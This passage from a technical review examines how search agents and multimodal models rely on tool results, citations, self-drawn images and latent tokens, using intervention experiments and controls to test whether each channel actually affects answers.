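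| Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Correct minus misleading | Correct minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 63.0 | 13.1 |

GPT-4o has the larger content effect but gains less from good search results. Most of its 63-point effect comes from misleading results that make it miss questions it could have answered without them. The test was severe because every search returned misleading text. When later searches could return correct evidence again, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1.

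A useful agent accepts good results and rejects bad ones, so an experimenter needs to measure both. Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with their own knowledge. This lowered adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to check conflicts by searching further lowered adoption less, to 70.0%, and left accuracy unchanged.

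More capable models are not reliably more selective about which tool results they accept. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that agents built on stronger models deferred more to a tool that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations.

### What the model already knows

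A model can score well on a search benchmark without finding much. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, with no tools, answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require long web searches, in at least one of four attempts. Six models averaged 26.1%. The average fell to 6.2% when the models searched a collection stripped of every document that supported the answer.

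If the models had answered from memory when the evidence was missing, the average would have stayed near 26%. The search results evidently kept them from giving correct answers they could have recalled, which *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls "parametric memory suppression". Some of the remaining documents closely resembled the missing evidence, so they may have misled the models rather than merely failed to help.

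Researchers can separate the contributions of memory and search by asking a model the same question three times: with no search result, with a true result and with a changed one. For example, they could ask when the Eiffel Tower opened and change the date in the result from 1889 to 1891.

| No result | True result | Changed result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | 1889 | The model knows the date and keeps to it |
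| 1889 | 1889 | 1891 | The model knows the date but lets the search overrule it |
| Wrong | 1889 | 1891 | The date comes from the search |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model uses neither result |

The first two cases look identical until the result changes. The run without a result is also an easy check to make before choosing a model for an experiment. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), DeepSeek matched 36.7% of the reference answers exactly without search, and Qwen3-32B matched 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers because its score would depend more on the evidence.

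Invented facts, such as Sethi and colleagues' fictional accounts, remove memory altogether. They test whether a model can use a tool when it has nothing else to rely on, but a model that passes may still ignore the tool on familiar questions. Recent facts are more realistic. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on events from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. Such questions lose their value once newer models have trained on the facts.

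When search results contain changed facts, they conflict with the agent's memory, and which one the agent follows depends on how believable the change is. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a document for each query and could make every document false. The agents still answered many questions correctly, evidently from memory. Zhang, Wan and colleagues used questions from the same dataset and found that agents given misleading evidence answered hardly any correctly. The two studies tested different agents, but the false documents in *DeepStress* also contained severe errors, which human annotators sometimes found easy to recognise.

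### Whether a cited passage produced the answer

Many search agents cite a passage for each statement. The passage can support the statement even if the model answered from memory and looked for a source afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a method that Wallat and colleagues introduced in 2025. They had a model answer from five passages, copied four words from a statement in its answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement, and ran the model again to see whether the citation moved.

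In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still available. Across three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, 13% of citations (145 of 1,123) moved in this way. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, 2.9% did. Three agents built on the same base model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

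A second version of the test shows why it needs a control. The researchers added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different statement, so the answer cited that passage every time even without the added words. With them, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of the reruns, which would look like a strong effect if there were no control for comparison.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the citations that moved as unfaithful, but the test shows only that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. The model may have used the article about Ledger the first time. Even when a citation stays in place, the model may have answered from memory and added it afterward. A more direct test would change the fact in the cited passage alone, then in every passage, and check each time whether the answer changes to match.

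## Testing images that the model draws as reasoning steps

The model draws an image from the question, the input image and its own earlier text, so the drawing brings in nothing new from outside the model, unlike a crop or a search result. Any benefit must therefore come from the process of drawing, as when someone sketches a route on a map they already have.

### How a model draws a picture and reads it back

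Lu and colleagues write the process as two steps:

$$v = \Phi_K(z \mid x, t) \qquad\qquad a = R(x, t, v)$$

Here $x$ is the question and input image, $t$ is the text so far, and $z$ is random noise. The drawing step $\Phi_K$ turns the noise into a picture $v$ over $K$ rounds of refinement. The reading step $R$ encodes the finished picture, adds it to the context and continues writing until it reaches the answer $a$.

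The picture can help as written steps do, by storing an intermediate result. But the model also sees $x$ in the reading step, so it can ignore the picture and answer from the original image.

ThinkMorph is a fine-tuned version of BAGEL, an open model that can read and generate images. BAGEL encodes each input picture twice, once for its meaning and once for its pixel detail (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026, *How and What to Imagine?*). If an experimenter hides only one encoding, the model can still get information about the picture from the other.

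ThinkMorph's developers trained it to draw for four kinds of task. It traces a path through a maze, reassembles a jigsaw, highlights part of a chart, or puts a red box around an object it has to find.

### Nine versions of the same drawing

Lu and colleagues held the question and the earlier text fixed and changed only the drawing. They compared nine versions: the normal drawing, a second drawing generated from new noise, three rougher ones, no drawing, a grey canvas, a copy of the input image, and raw noise. The table shows ThinkMorph's percentage accuracy in the main conditions.

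| Task | Own drawing | No drawing | Grey canvas | Copy of input | Raw noise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (VSP) | 72.2 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 20.3 | Causal |
| Jigsaws (VisPuzzle) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | Decorative |
| Jigsaws (BLINK) | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 59.3 | Decorative |
| Similar-looking pictures (MMVP) | 81.3 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 73.0 | Decorative |
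| Bar charts (ChartQA) | 75.7 | 74.8 | – | – | – | Decorative |
| Small details (V\*) | 58.1 | 64.9 | – | – | – | Harmful |

The classes come from McNemar's test on the first two columns. A drawing is causal if omitting it significantly lowers accuracy, harmful if omitting it significantly raises accuracy, and decorative if omitting it doesn't significantly change accuracy. The names are a little misleading, since a harmful drawing also has a causal effect on the answer.

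The maze result is convincing. Four different ways of removing the route all left accuracy between 20% and 27%, so the model depends on the route itself, not just on having a picture in that position.

For the two sets of jigsaws and MMVP, Lu and colleagues' confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than 2.3 points from omitting the drawing. Omitting it left 95% to 97% of answers unchanged, about the same share as redrawing it. The evidence that drawings matter little is weaker for charts, where 78.6% of answers stayed the same without the drawing, while 86% matched between two text-only runs. Drawings may therefore make some chart answers right and others wrong.

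A drawing can have no effect on the answer because the model has already given one. On 41% of the BLINK jigsaws and 28% of the MMVP questions, ThinkMorph wrote its answer before it drew anything, and it kept that answer 98% of the time. Early answers can't explain why the drawings had no effect on the remaining questions, where the model presumably relied on the original image.

The class depends on the model as well as the task. Bagel-Zebra-CoT, another model built on BAGEL, scored 52.9% on V\* with its drawings and 40.3% without them, so its drawings are causal on this benchmark, whereas ThinkMorph's are harmful. ThinkMorph did best on V\* when it answered immediately, without reasoning (71.7%). Answering immediately was the best option in nine of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Lu and colleagues used ten labelled questions per combination to choose between answering immediately,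 reasoning in text and drawing. This raised average accuracy from 60.7%, when the models always drew, to 65.1%.

### Why noise and omission disagree

On MMVP, replacing the drawings with raw noise lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, while omitting them lowered it by only 0.3. A test with noise alone would therefore have exaggerated the value of the drawings, as it did for Monet's latent tokens. A test with omission alone can also mislead, because it might suggest that the model's answers are unaffected by the image at that step, when the drop under noise shows that they are affected.

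Replacing ThinkMorph's drawings with noise hurt its performance, so the model evidently processes whatever image is in the drawing's place. But its own drawings add nothing useful on this task, since replacing them with a copy of the input or a grey canvas did not hurt performance significantly. The damage from noise therefore seems to come from how strange the noise is.

The nine versions don't include a clean drawing that supports the wrong answer, which would be a useful replacement to test. For a jigsaw, this would be a neatly assembled picture with the wrong piece in it. If ThinkMorph then chose that piece, its answers would depend on the drawings even though it can answer without them.

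### Tasks whose answer is a picture

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared drawings with text in the same traces. They built 300 kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes, Sudoku, pattern completion, and moving or rotating objects. A program generates each puzzle, and for the 100 kinds in the benchmark, another program scores the model's final picture from 0 to 1. They trained SenseNova-U1, an open model that generates both text and images, on traces that alternate between the two.

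They then disturbed either the text or the images partway through a trace. In a separate experiment, they trained other versions of the model with one channel reduced from the start.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on full traces, nothing disturbed | 0.638 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 |
| Intermediate text contradicted, such as "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
| Intermediate image removed | 0.099 |
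| Intermediate image covered in strong noise | 0.190 |
| Trained with meaningless text in place of the reasoning | 0.629 |
| Trained with a single image in place of the sequence | 0.527 |

Disturbing the images did four to five times as much damage as disturbing the text, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse for crops. False text did no more harm than missing text, so wrong sentences seldom overrode the picture.

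The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction, because strong noise is a harsher disturbance than changing "left" to "right". Removing an intermediate image was nearly as damaging as removing the original puzzle, which reduced the score to 0.064. But the version trained to draw only one image scored 0.527, so a model can work out much of the answer without the intermediate images. Part of the fall to 0.099 must therefore come from interrupting a model that normally continues from its last image.

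The same comparison for text gives a similar result. The model's performance fell by 0.105 when the researchers removed its text, but a version trained on meaningless text performed only 0.009 worse than the original. A model can therefore come to depend on a channel even when it could have learned to perform almost as well without it.

Xu and colleagues chose puzzles that favour images. Solving them depends on changes in a picture, and the answer is also a picture, so each intermediate image is a partly finished answer. The results may not carry over to questions with a written answer.

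### A drawing that repeats the original image

A drawing that the model doesn't use may still contain all the information it needs to answer. In *SelfThinker*, Chen and Huang (2026) trained ThinkMorph to answer without drawing by having it imitate a copy of itself that could also see a helpful drawing. They then tested the model on 1,092 search puzzles. Each puzzle was a canvas of five to eight coloured shapes with a question such as "What colour is the triangle?" The model received the puzzle with its drawing, the puzzle alone, or the drawing alone.

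| Model | Puzzle and drawing | Puzzle alone | Drawing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkMorph | 45.9% | 39.7% | 35.4% |
| SelfThinker, trained on search puzzles | 99.0% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| SelfThinker, trained only on mazes | 92.9% | 92.9% | 89.1% |

Removing either the drawing or the puzzle alone barely lowered SelfThinker's accuracy, so the two images are redundant. Without either one, the model would have to guess among eight colours or five shapes, and would be right between 12.5% and 20% of the time. The interaction is therefore about −80 points, meaning that removing both images would lower accuracy by about 80 points more than the two separate drops combined.

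The 99% scores are partly due to the model's training on these same puzzles. The version trained only on mazes shows the same redundancy without that training.

### Opposite results for ThinkMorph

In Chen and Huang's test, the drawing raised the original ThinkMorph's accuracy by 6.1 points. On V\*, Lu and colleagues found that drawing lowered it by 6.8. Both tasks involve finding an object, but the tests differ in several ways:

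- **Items:** V\* uses real, high-resolution photographs, while the search puzzles are simple synthetic canvases 384 pixels wide.
- **Choice of drawings:** Lu and colleagues used whatever ThinkMorph drew. Chen and Huang had a further-trained version of ThinkMorph draw six pictures per puzzle. They kept the one that most raised the probability of the right answer, and only if it beat a threshold set by drawings for other puzzles.
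- **Position in the trace:** Lu and colleagues left the drawing in its usual place, after the text that led to it. Chen and Huang added it as a second input image, without that text.

Selecting the drawings by ThinkMorph's own probabilities is enough to make a positive result likely. Changing the drawings' position also affects the result. On mazes, where ThinkMorph relies on its drawings in an ordinary trace, adding an unselected drawing as a second image lowered the log probability of the right answer by 9.1 on average.

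Studies also disable drawing in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. When Chen and Huang disabled it, ThinkMorph often stopped at the marker where a picture should begin. Across five benchmarks, it gave a final answer to only 32% to 73% of questions. Lu and colleagues instead made the model continue writing past that point. This difference probably helps to explain why ThinkMorph scored 53.9% on V\* without drawings in one paper and 64.9% in the other. With drawings, it scored 58.1%, which would look like a gain over the first score but is a loss against the second.

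The same fault may have affected the search puzzles. When Chen and Huang added the correct answer to the prompt as text, ThinkMorph still scored only 40.7%, so failing to find the shape can't be the main cause of its low scores. The drawing may have helped by making the model less likely to stop early, which would be a presence effect. Substituting a drawing from another puzzle would test this.

### When drawing matters

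Mazes suit drawing because each move depends on where the previous moves led. A picture can show the whole route at once, while in text the model has to keep track of every position and obstacle. Chen and Huang's results from training ThinkMorph to solve mazes without drawing are consistent with this. Training it on its own best maze drawings raised its accuracy only from 1.2% to 2.0%, and their best version reached 15.8%. But these scores may be too low, because Lu and colleagues had to change the benchmark's standard prompt to stop ThinkMorph from copying the worked example.

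A model may not rely on its drawings even when the task is spatial. In a jigsaw task, it can compare the candidate pieces in the original image without building up a state over many steps. Yang and colleagues found little use of drawings even on questions that require combining two views of a room. They trained BAGEL to draw a picture that joined the views, then blocked its access to the finished drawing when it answered. In the model with standard training, blocking access hardly changed accuracy.

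A drawing helps only if the right picture is useful and the model can draw it. Yang and colleagues tested these conditions separately by giving pictures to another model, Qwen3-VL-235B. It scored 56.7% from the two views alone. Adding a correct panorama raised the score to 67.5%, but a panorama drawn by BAGEL left it at 56.7%. A correct view from above raised the score by 2.9 points, while BAGEL's version lowered it by 0.7.

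The model must also be able to read the picture. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had BAGEL draw pictures as reasoning steps for 500 spatial questions, without training it to do so. Accuracy fell from 47.4% with text alone to 41.2% with the drawings. Replacing the drawings with correct pictures raised it only to 42.0%, so poor drawing explains little of the loss.

Chen and Huang found a similar limit in ThinkMorph. They measured how often a correct helper picture raised the probability of the right answer more than a picture from another question did, with 0.5 being chance. The rate was 0.95 for mazes from ThinkMorph's training set. For visual search and charts, it was only 0.52 to 0.53, so ThinkMorph got little from the kind of picture it had learned to draw for those tasks.

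After training, Gu and colleagues' own model answered 31.3% of questions correctly when it drew and 18.5% when it didn't, on the same problems from MMSI, a set of spatial questions about several images. But the model chose when to draw, so the traces may have differed in other ways. Drawings with serious defects also went with more wrong answers, 67.8% against 47.4%, though an earlier mistake in the trace may cause both the bad drawing and the wrong answer.

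Effects are smaller on general questions. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), BAGEL's average on three general benchmarks rose from 62.6% to 63.4% when it drew a picture from its own instructions, and to 64.9% when it drew one from GPT-4o-mini's instructions. *UniPath* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, was 3.4 points lower with a generated picture than with a written step in the same place.

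Cheng and colleagues' comparison with a cache helps explain this pattern. A stored picture is useful when later steps need visual information that is slow to recover from the original image or that the original does not show. The same researchers gave models four kinds of intermediate step, and GPT-4o's scores for three of them are below, in percent.

| Task | No added step | Written description | Edited image | Generated image |
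|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking pictures (MMVP) | 74.3 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Object attributes (V\*) | 54.8 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Updating a picture during reasoning (CoMT) | 37.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 46.5 |

A description helped more than either kind of image when the model had to recognise something it could name. When the picture had to change during the reasoning, a description was almost useless, but both kinds of image helped considerably. A separate program, DALL-E 3, made the generated images, so these results show what a model can do with a picture rather than what it gains from its own drawings. There was also no comparison with irrelevant pictures, so part of each gain could come from the mere presence of a picture.

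Cheng and colleagues also had people rate the intermediate steps. Accuracy correlated strongly with how clearly a step expressed the relevant visual logic (above 0.8), but hardly at all with how faithfully it reproduced the original image (below 0.15). ThinkMorph's results on mazes fit this pattern well. A rough eight-step sketch led to the same route as the finished drawing in 65.8% of mazes, slightly more often than a second finished drawing did. When Lu and colleagues had the model draw such sketches until three gave the same answer, accuracy rose from 71.7% with a single finished drawing to 80.3%, and the model needed fewer drawing steps in total.

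## Testing latent tokens

A latent token is a list of a few thousand numbers, so a person can't spot a wrong digit in it by looking, as they could in a drawn image. Researchers have tried to read latent tokens by converting each vector into the word it most resembles. In models that do arithmetic, this often yields intermediate results of the calculation. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) applied the same conversion to a control model that had ordinary placeholder tokens in place of latent ones. They found more intermediate results in the control than in CODI, a latent-token model that earlier researchers had described as using its latent tokens as a scratchpad. Finding a readable number in a vector is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, and interventions matter more for this channel than for any other.

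### How a model learns to reason in vectors

Most systems that reason about pictures in latent tokens learn from helper images. For the bakery question, the helper image might be a crop of the door. A vision encoder turns the crop into features, and the developers average these into a small, fixed number of vectors, $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_K$. These are the ideal latents. The model then trains on sequences that contain the question, the photograph, a marker that opens the latent block, the latents, a closing marker and the answer. Viveiros and colleagues write the training loss as

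$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

The first term penalises wrong words. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises the distance $\ell$ between each vector the model produces, $\hat z_k$, and the ideal one. Developers often follow this training with reinforcement learning, which drops the second term and rewards correct answers.

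The model has no helper image when someone uses it. After writing the opening marker, it produces perhaps 6 to 12 vectors from the question and photograph, then returns to words. Like drawn images, latent tokens therefore bring in nothing from outside the model.

The main systems differ in where their ideal latents come from. LanteRn encodes only the crop, while LVR encodes the whole photograph and keeps the features from the relevant region. Monet uses the hidden states of a teacher model that has seen the crop. ILVR spreads several blocks of latents through the text and takes the ideal ones from a slowly updated copy of itself.

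### Latents that look alike

Li and colleagues gave Monet and LVR 100 questions from five benchmarks, and tested a third system, Mirage, on spatial planning. Latent vectors at the same position pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the picture or question, and they grew more alike with each step. Within a single answer, LVR's latents became almost identical by the second step and Monet's by the fifth.

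Similar vectors can still hold different information. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and a later layer could respond to that difference. Monet's ideal latents are themselves this similar to one another. Viveiros and colleagues tested the latents more directly by ranking 300 sets of ideal latents by their closeness to those the model had produced for a question. The right set was among the ten closest in 6% to 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% by chance, so the model's latents evidently contain some of the right content, but very little.

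To measure the effect on answers, Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector.

| Benchmark | Monet's own latents | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.1% | 70.1% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% | 46.2% |

The change on V\* is equivalent to one test question. Mirage was just as insensitive to a fixed vector and to noise, with changes of at most 0.8 points. The one exception was setting its latents close to zero, which made one version repeat itself and fall from 77.0% to 35.5%.

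Li and colleagues tested Monet's latents alone on 30 questions, but these asked about different attributes from the question that had produced the latents, which made the test harder. Latents that held only the colour of a glove would not have helped answer a question about its material. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Beyond Visual Memory*. They blanked the photograph, kept the original question and inserted the latents from a run with the photograph in view. One model scored 84.5% with the photograph, 22.8% without it, and 27.6% with the latents in its place. The latents thus recovered about 8% of the loss, although this estimate comes from a small set of usable examples.

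Li and colleagues then trained a model, CapImagine, to describe in words what the helper image would show. It scored 85.9% on V\* and 54.8% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, well above Monet. CapImagine trained on 17,000 examples that had passed a quality filter, and much of the gain came from this better data. A version trained on the same examples, but with a single placeholder token in place of each description, scored 82.7% and 53.5%. The descriptions added about three points on V\*, one on MME-RealWorld-Lite, and nothing on HR-Bench 4K. Filtering does not explain the whole advantage over latents, however, because Monet reached only 79.6% on V\* when retrained on the same examples.

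When another model rewrote CapImagine's descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell to 22.5%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the words have a much stronger causal influence than latents. But the interventions were unequal, because the false descriptions supported a wrong answer while the fixed vector didn't support any answer. False descriptions can evidently lower accuracy by more than 60 points, but the version with placeholders suggests that the original descriptions raise it by only about three.

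### Is one harmless replacement enough?

Viveiros and colleagues tested their replacements on all four of their systems, two of them before and after reinforcement learning. They also supplied ideal latents for questions from VisCoT, a dataset where people marked the region relevant to each question. The table gives percentage accuracy on VisCoT.

| Model | Own latents | Unrelated picture | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Ideal |
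|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, before | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, after | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, before | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, after | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Ideal latents raised accuracy by at most four points, so the poor quality of the models' own latents cannot be the main reason they have so little effect. In every row, at least one uninformative replacement also did about as well as the model's own latents. The same was true on V\* and on BLINK, a set of perception questions.

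Viveiros and colleagues argue that one such replacement is enough to show that a model did not need the content of its own tokens to reach its accuracy, provided it is just as accurate with tokens that contain nothing about the picture. This argument is sound, and it is a reason not to read too much into results such as the earlier Monet's fall to 41% when its tokens were replaced with zeros.

Latents may still influence the answer. LVR scored five points higher when it skipped its latents than when it produced them, so producing them seems to make its answers worse. The latents' content also had some effect. LVR scored four points higher with ideal latents than with latents from an unrelated picture, and the later Monet scored five points higher in the same comparison. The same procedure produced both kinds of latents, so unfamiliarity to the model does not explain these differences, and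 chance is unlikely to explain them with 3,000 questions.

A harmless replacement also doesn't rule out redundancy, since a model that normally uses its latents could use the photograph instead when they are zeroed. To test for this, an experimenter needs latents that support a different answer.

Guo and colleagues ran such a test by moving latents from one question's run into another's, including between questions about the same photograph. The model then gave the first question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. The model is right about two thirds of the time, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one about 11% of the time. This is the right baseline, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, which Guo and colleagues use for comparison. The moved latents therefore seem to have had little effect, which makes it less likely that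 the models normally get their answers from latents.

Latents can go unused even when they vary with the input. Guo and colleagues also tested a system of their own, MVH, whose ideal latents summarise the whole picture and add the patches most relevant to the question. Its latents had an average similarity of 0.68 across questions, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet. When the researchers replaced the latents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors, average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six versions they tested.

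### Conflicting results for UniVLR

In *UniVLR*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that produces 12 latent tokens and then answers, without writing any reasoning. To train it, they rendered each written reasoning step as an image, placed it beside the helper image, and used the features of the combined image as targets for the latent tokens. UniVLR is a promising place to look for latents that affect the answer, because there is no written reasoning that could determine it instead.

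Jiang and colleagues changed the latents on HR-Bench in three ways, and accuracy fell each time. Replacing the latents with zeros lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on the HR-Bench 8K questions that involve several objects. Repeating the first latent in every position lowered it from 78.8% to 73.0% on those about a single object. They conclude that the latents carry task-relevant information. Park and colleagues tested UniVLR with latents from a blank image, latents from a question with a different answer, and noise scaled to the size of the real vectors. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points.

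| | Jiang and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | Zeros, added noise, first latent repeated | Blank image, another question, scaled noise |
| Largest reported change | 5.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Questions | HR-Bench | A change of this size would be one question on V\* |
| Photograph still in view | Yes | Yes |

The choice of replacement can explain much of the difference in results. Zeros and a single repeated vector are unlike anything UniVLR was trained on, whereas latents from another question look ordinary but contain the wrong content. If content mattered, using latents from another question should have done harm. The noise results are harder to reconcile, although Jiang and colleagues added noise to the latents while Park and colleagues replaced the latents with noise, possibly at a different strength.

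The drops are also less certain than they look, because the 400 answers cover only 100 questions in four versions each. The fall of 5.6 points is about 22 answers. Assuming 15% of the answers changed, the standard error would be about 1.9 points if all 400 were independent and about 3.8 points if the four versions of a question always changed together. The drop is therefore between about 1.5 and 3 standard errors. But every change Jiang and colleagues made lowered accuracy, which would not often happen by chance alone.

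Both results could be correct if UniVLR needs familiar vectors in the latent positions but not the right ones. *CALR* (2026) reports this pattern in a related system, also trained on pictures of written reasoning. Deleting or randomising that system's latents lowered accuracy by about 42 points, whereas using latents from a different problem made little difference. This explanation also fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that UniVLR does worst with no latents at all, since that finding concerns whether latents are present, not whether they are the right ones.

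An experimenter could settle the matter by running the same copy of UniVLR with all six replacements on V\*, HR-Bench 8K and the 1,919 questions of MME-RealWorld-Lite, and counting the answers that differ from an unmodified rerun. The decisive condition is using latents from another question on HR-Bench. If these don't lower the score but zeros do, Jiang and colleagues measured a reaction to strange input. If they also lower it by about five points, the latents' content matters on HR-Bench, and the two papers disagree because they used different tasks.

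### Extra computation or content

Latent tokens might help even if their content is useless, because each extra position gives the model another pass through its layers, and later words can use the results. A comparison model trained with placeholders (called pause tokens) in place of latent tokens tests this possibility.

Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn and a placeholder version on the same data. Both scored 79% on new questions about ordinary photographs, even though LanteRn received ideal latents during the test, so the latents' content added nothing measurable there. On masked photographs, the positive control, LanteRn led by 16 points, which shows that the comparison can detect useful content.

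Both models had the extra computation, so their tie does not show that it helped. The interventions on finished models suggest that it usually does not. Skipping the latents removes the extra passes, yet no model in the VisCoT table lost more than two points. Missing computation might still explain ILVR's larger loss on V\*.

Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025), in *Mull-Tokens*, compared models with and without placeholder tokens. The placeholders are fixed symbols, so the model does not feed its hidden states back as input, but it can still store information at those positions. A model trained only to give answers scored 61.4% on BLINK. Adding 20 placeholders and training on answers alone gave 59.2%, so extra computation alone did not help. Accuracy rose to 65.9% when the researchers first trained the placeholders to predict written reasoning, and to 66.8% when they first trained them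 on both text and helper images.

Ray and colleagues conclude that the information in the tokens is crucial. But the first stage of training also exposed the whole model to worked solutions, which could have improved its answers even if it ignored the tokens. Replacing the tokens' hidden states with those from another question would distinguish between these explanations.

The markers around the latents may account for some of the benefit. Guo and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly with latents and wrongly when they removed both latents and markers. Restoring the markers with nothing between them brought back 78% to 100% of the correct answers in most versions of MVH and ILVR. Some would have returned by chance, because the researchers had selected questions the model failed in one condition. Still, two markers provide very little computation and no visual content,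 so they probably work as a learned cue that changes how the model answers. Some models depend on the markers so much that zeroing them caused repetitive loops.

There may be little benefit from latent tokens to explain. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the base model averaged 63.5% on four benchmarks. Ordinary training and reinforcement learning without latents raised this to 66.9%, compared with 67.6% for Monet and 69.7% for MVH.

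### Latent reasoning without pictures

Latents can matter much more in models that work only with text. Aswal and colleagues studied Coconut and CODI, two designs built on the small language model GPT-2. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latents, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into latents. They trained each design on school arithmetic and on logic problems that require following links through a graph, then removed the latents at test time. The table shows percentage accuracy.

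| Model | Arithmetic | Latents removed | Graph problems | Latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Placeholders, trained like Coconut | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |

Coconut and the placeholder model followed the same training plan, but Coconut scored nine points higher on arithmetic, so feeding hidden states back seems to have helped beyond what the extra positions provided. On graph problems the gap was under three points, and neither model relied on its latents or placeholders.

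Coconut's fall to 7.7% probably overstates what its latents contribute, because removing them also puts the model in a situation its final training stage did not include. The mixed-stage version continued to train on examples from other stages, and it did better on arithmetic without latents, perhaps because it had learned to write out the steps when it had no latents.

A second experiment gives better evidence about content. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied internal vectors from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the first run's output:

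$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{first run} \,\|\, \text{second run with copied vectors})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{first run} \,\|\, \text{second run})}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On arithmetic, copying all the latents restored the output of Coconut and CODI more than copying the vectors at the question's words did, so the latents carried problem-specific content that the models used. On graph problems, copying the latents restored nothing. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on one latent at a time in the same two designs. Aswal and colleagues summarise the result as an uneven spread of influence across the steps.

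The task explains part of the contrast with visual models. An arithmetic problem doesn't state its intermediate results, so the model has to compute and store them, whereas the content of a crop is already in the photograph. Training may also contribute. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes text-only latents that have no target of their own and are trained only on errors in the final answer. They can take whatever form helps the model answer, while visual latents are trained to resemble a helper image whether or not that image helps.

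## Why training leaves a channel unused, and how to make a model use it

Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way lowers its loss or raises its reward. If the model can already get the right answer from the question and the photograph, training gives it little reason to also use a crop or a latent token. Researchers have offered three explanations for the neglected channels that the audits found. An easier channel may take away the learning signal, the reward may not depend on how the model reached its answer, or the channel may contain no information beyond what is in the input.

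### An easier channel takes away the learning signal

Suppose a model chooses between two closing times by adding a score from the text, $s_T$, to a score from the image, $s_V$, where positive scores favour the correct time. The logistic loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_T + s_V)}\right)$$

Training moves the parameters of each branch, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_V$, against the gradient of this loss:

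$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} = -r\,\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial \theta_T} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_V} = -r\,\frac{\partial s_V}{\partial \theta_V} \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_T + s_V}}$$

Both branches share the factor $r$, the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start, both scores are zero and $r$ is 0.5. If the text branch learns first and reaches a score of 4 while the image score is still zero, $r$ falls to 0.018. The image branch then gets a signal about 1/28 as strong as at the start, although it has not learned anything.

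Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, made this argument for networks that classify video clips from sound and pictures. A network they trained on VGGSound, a dataset of everyday sounds with video, beat networks that had only sound or only pictures, but each of its branches was worse than a network trained on that input alone. The picture branch suffered more, as expected on a dataset designed around sound. To correct this, they slow the learning of whichever branch is currently more confident.

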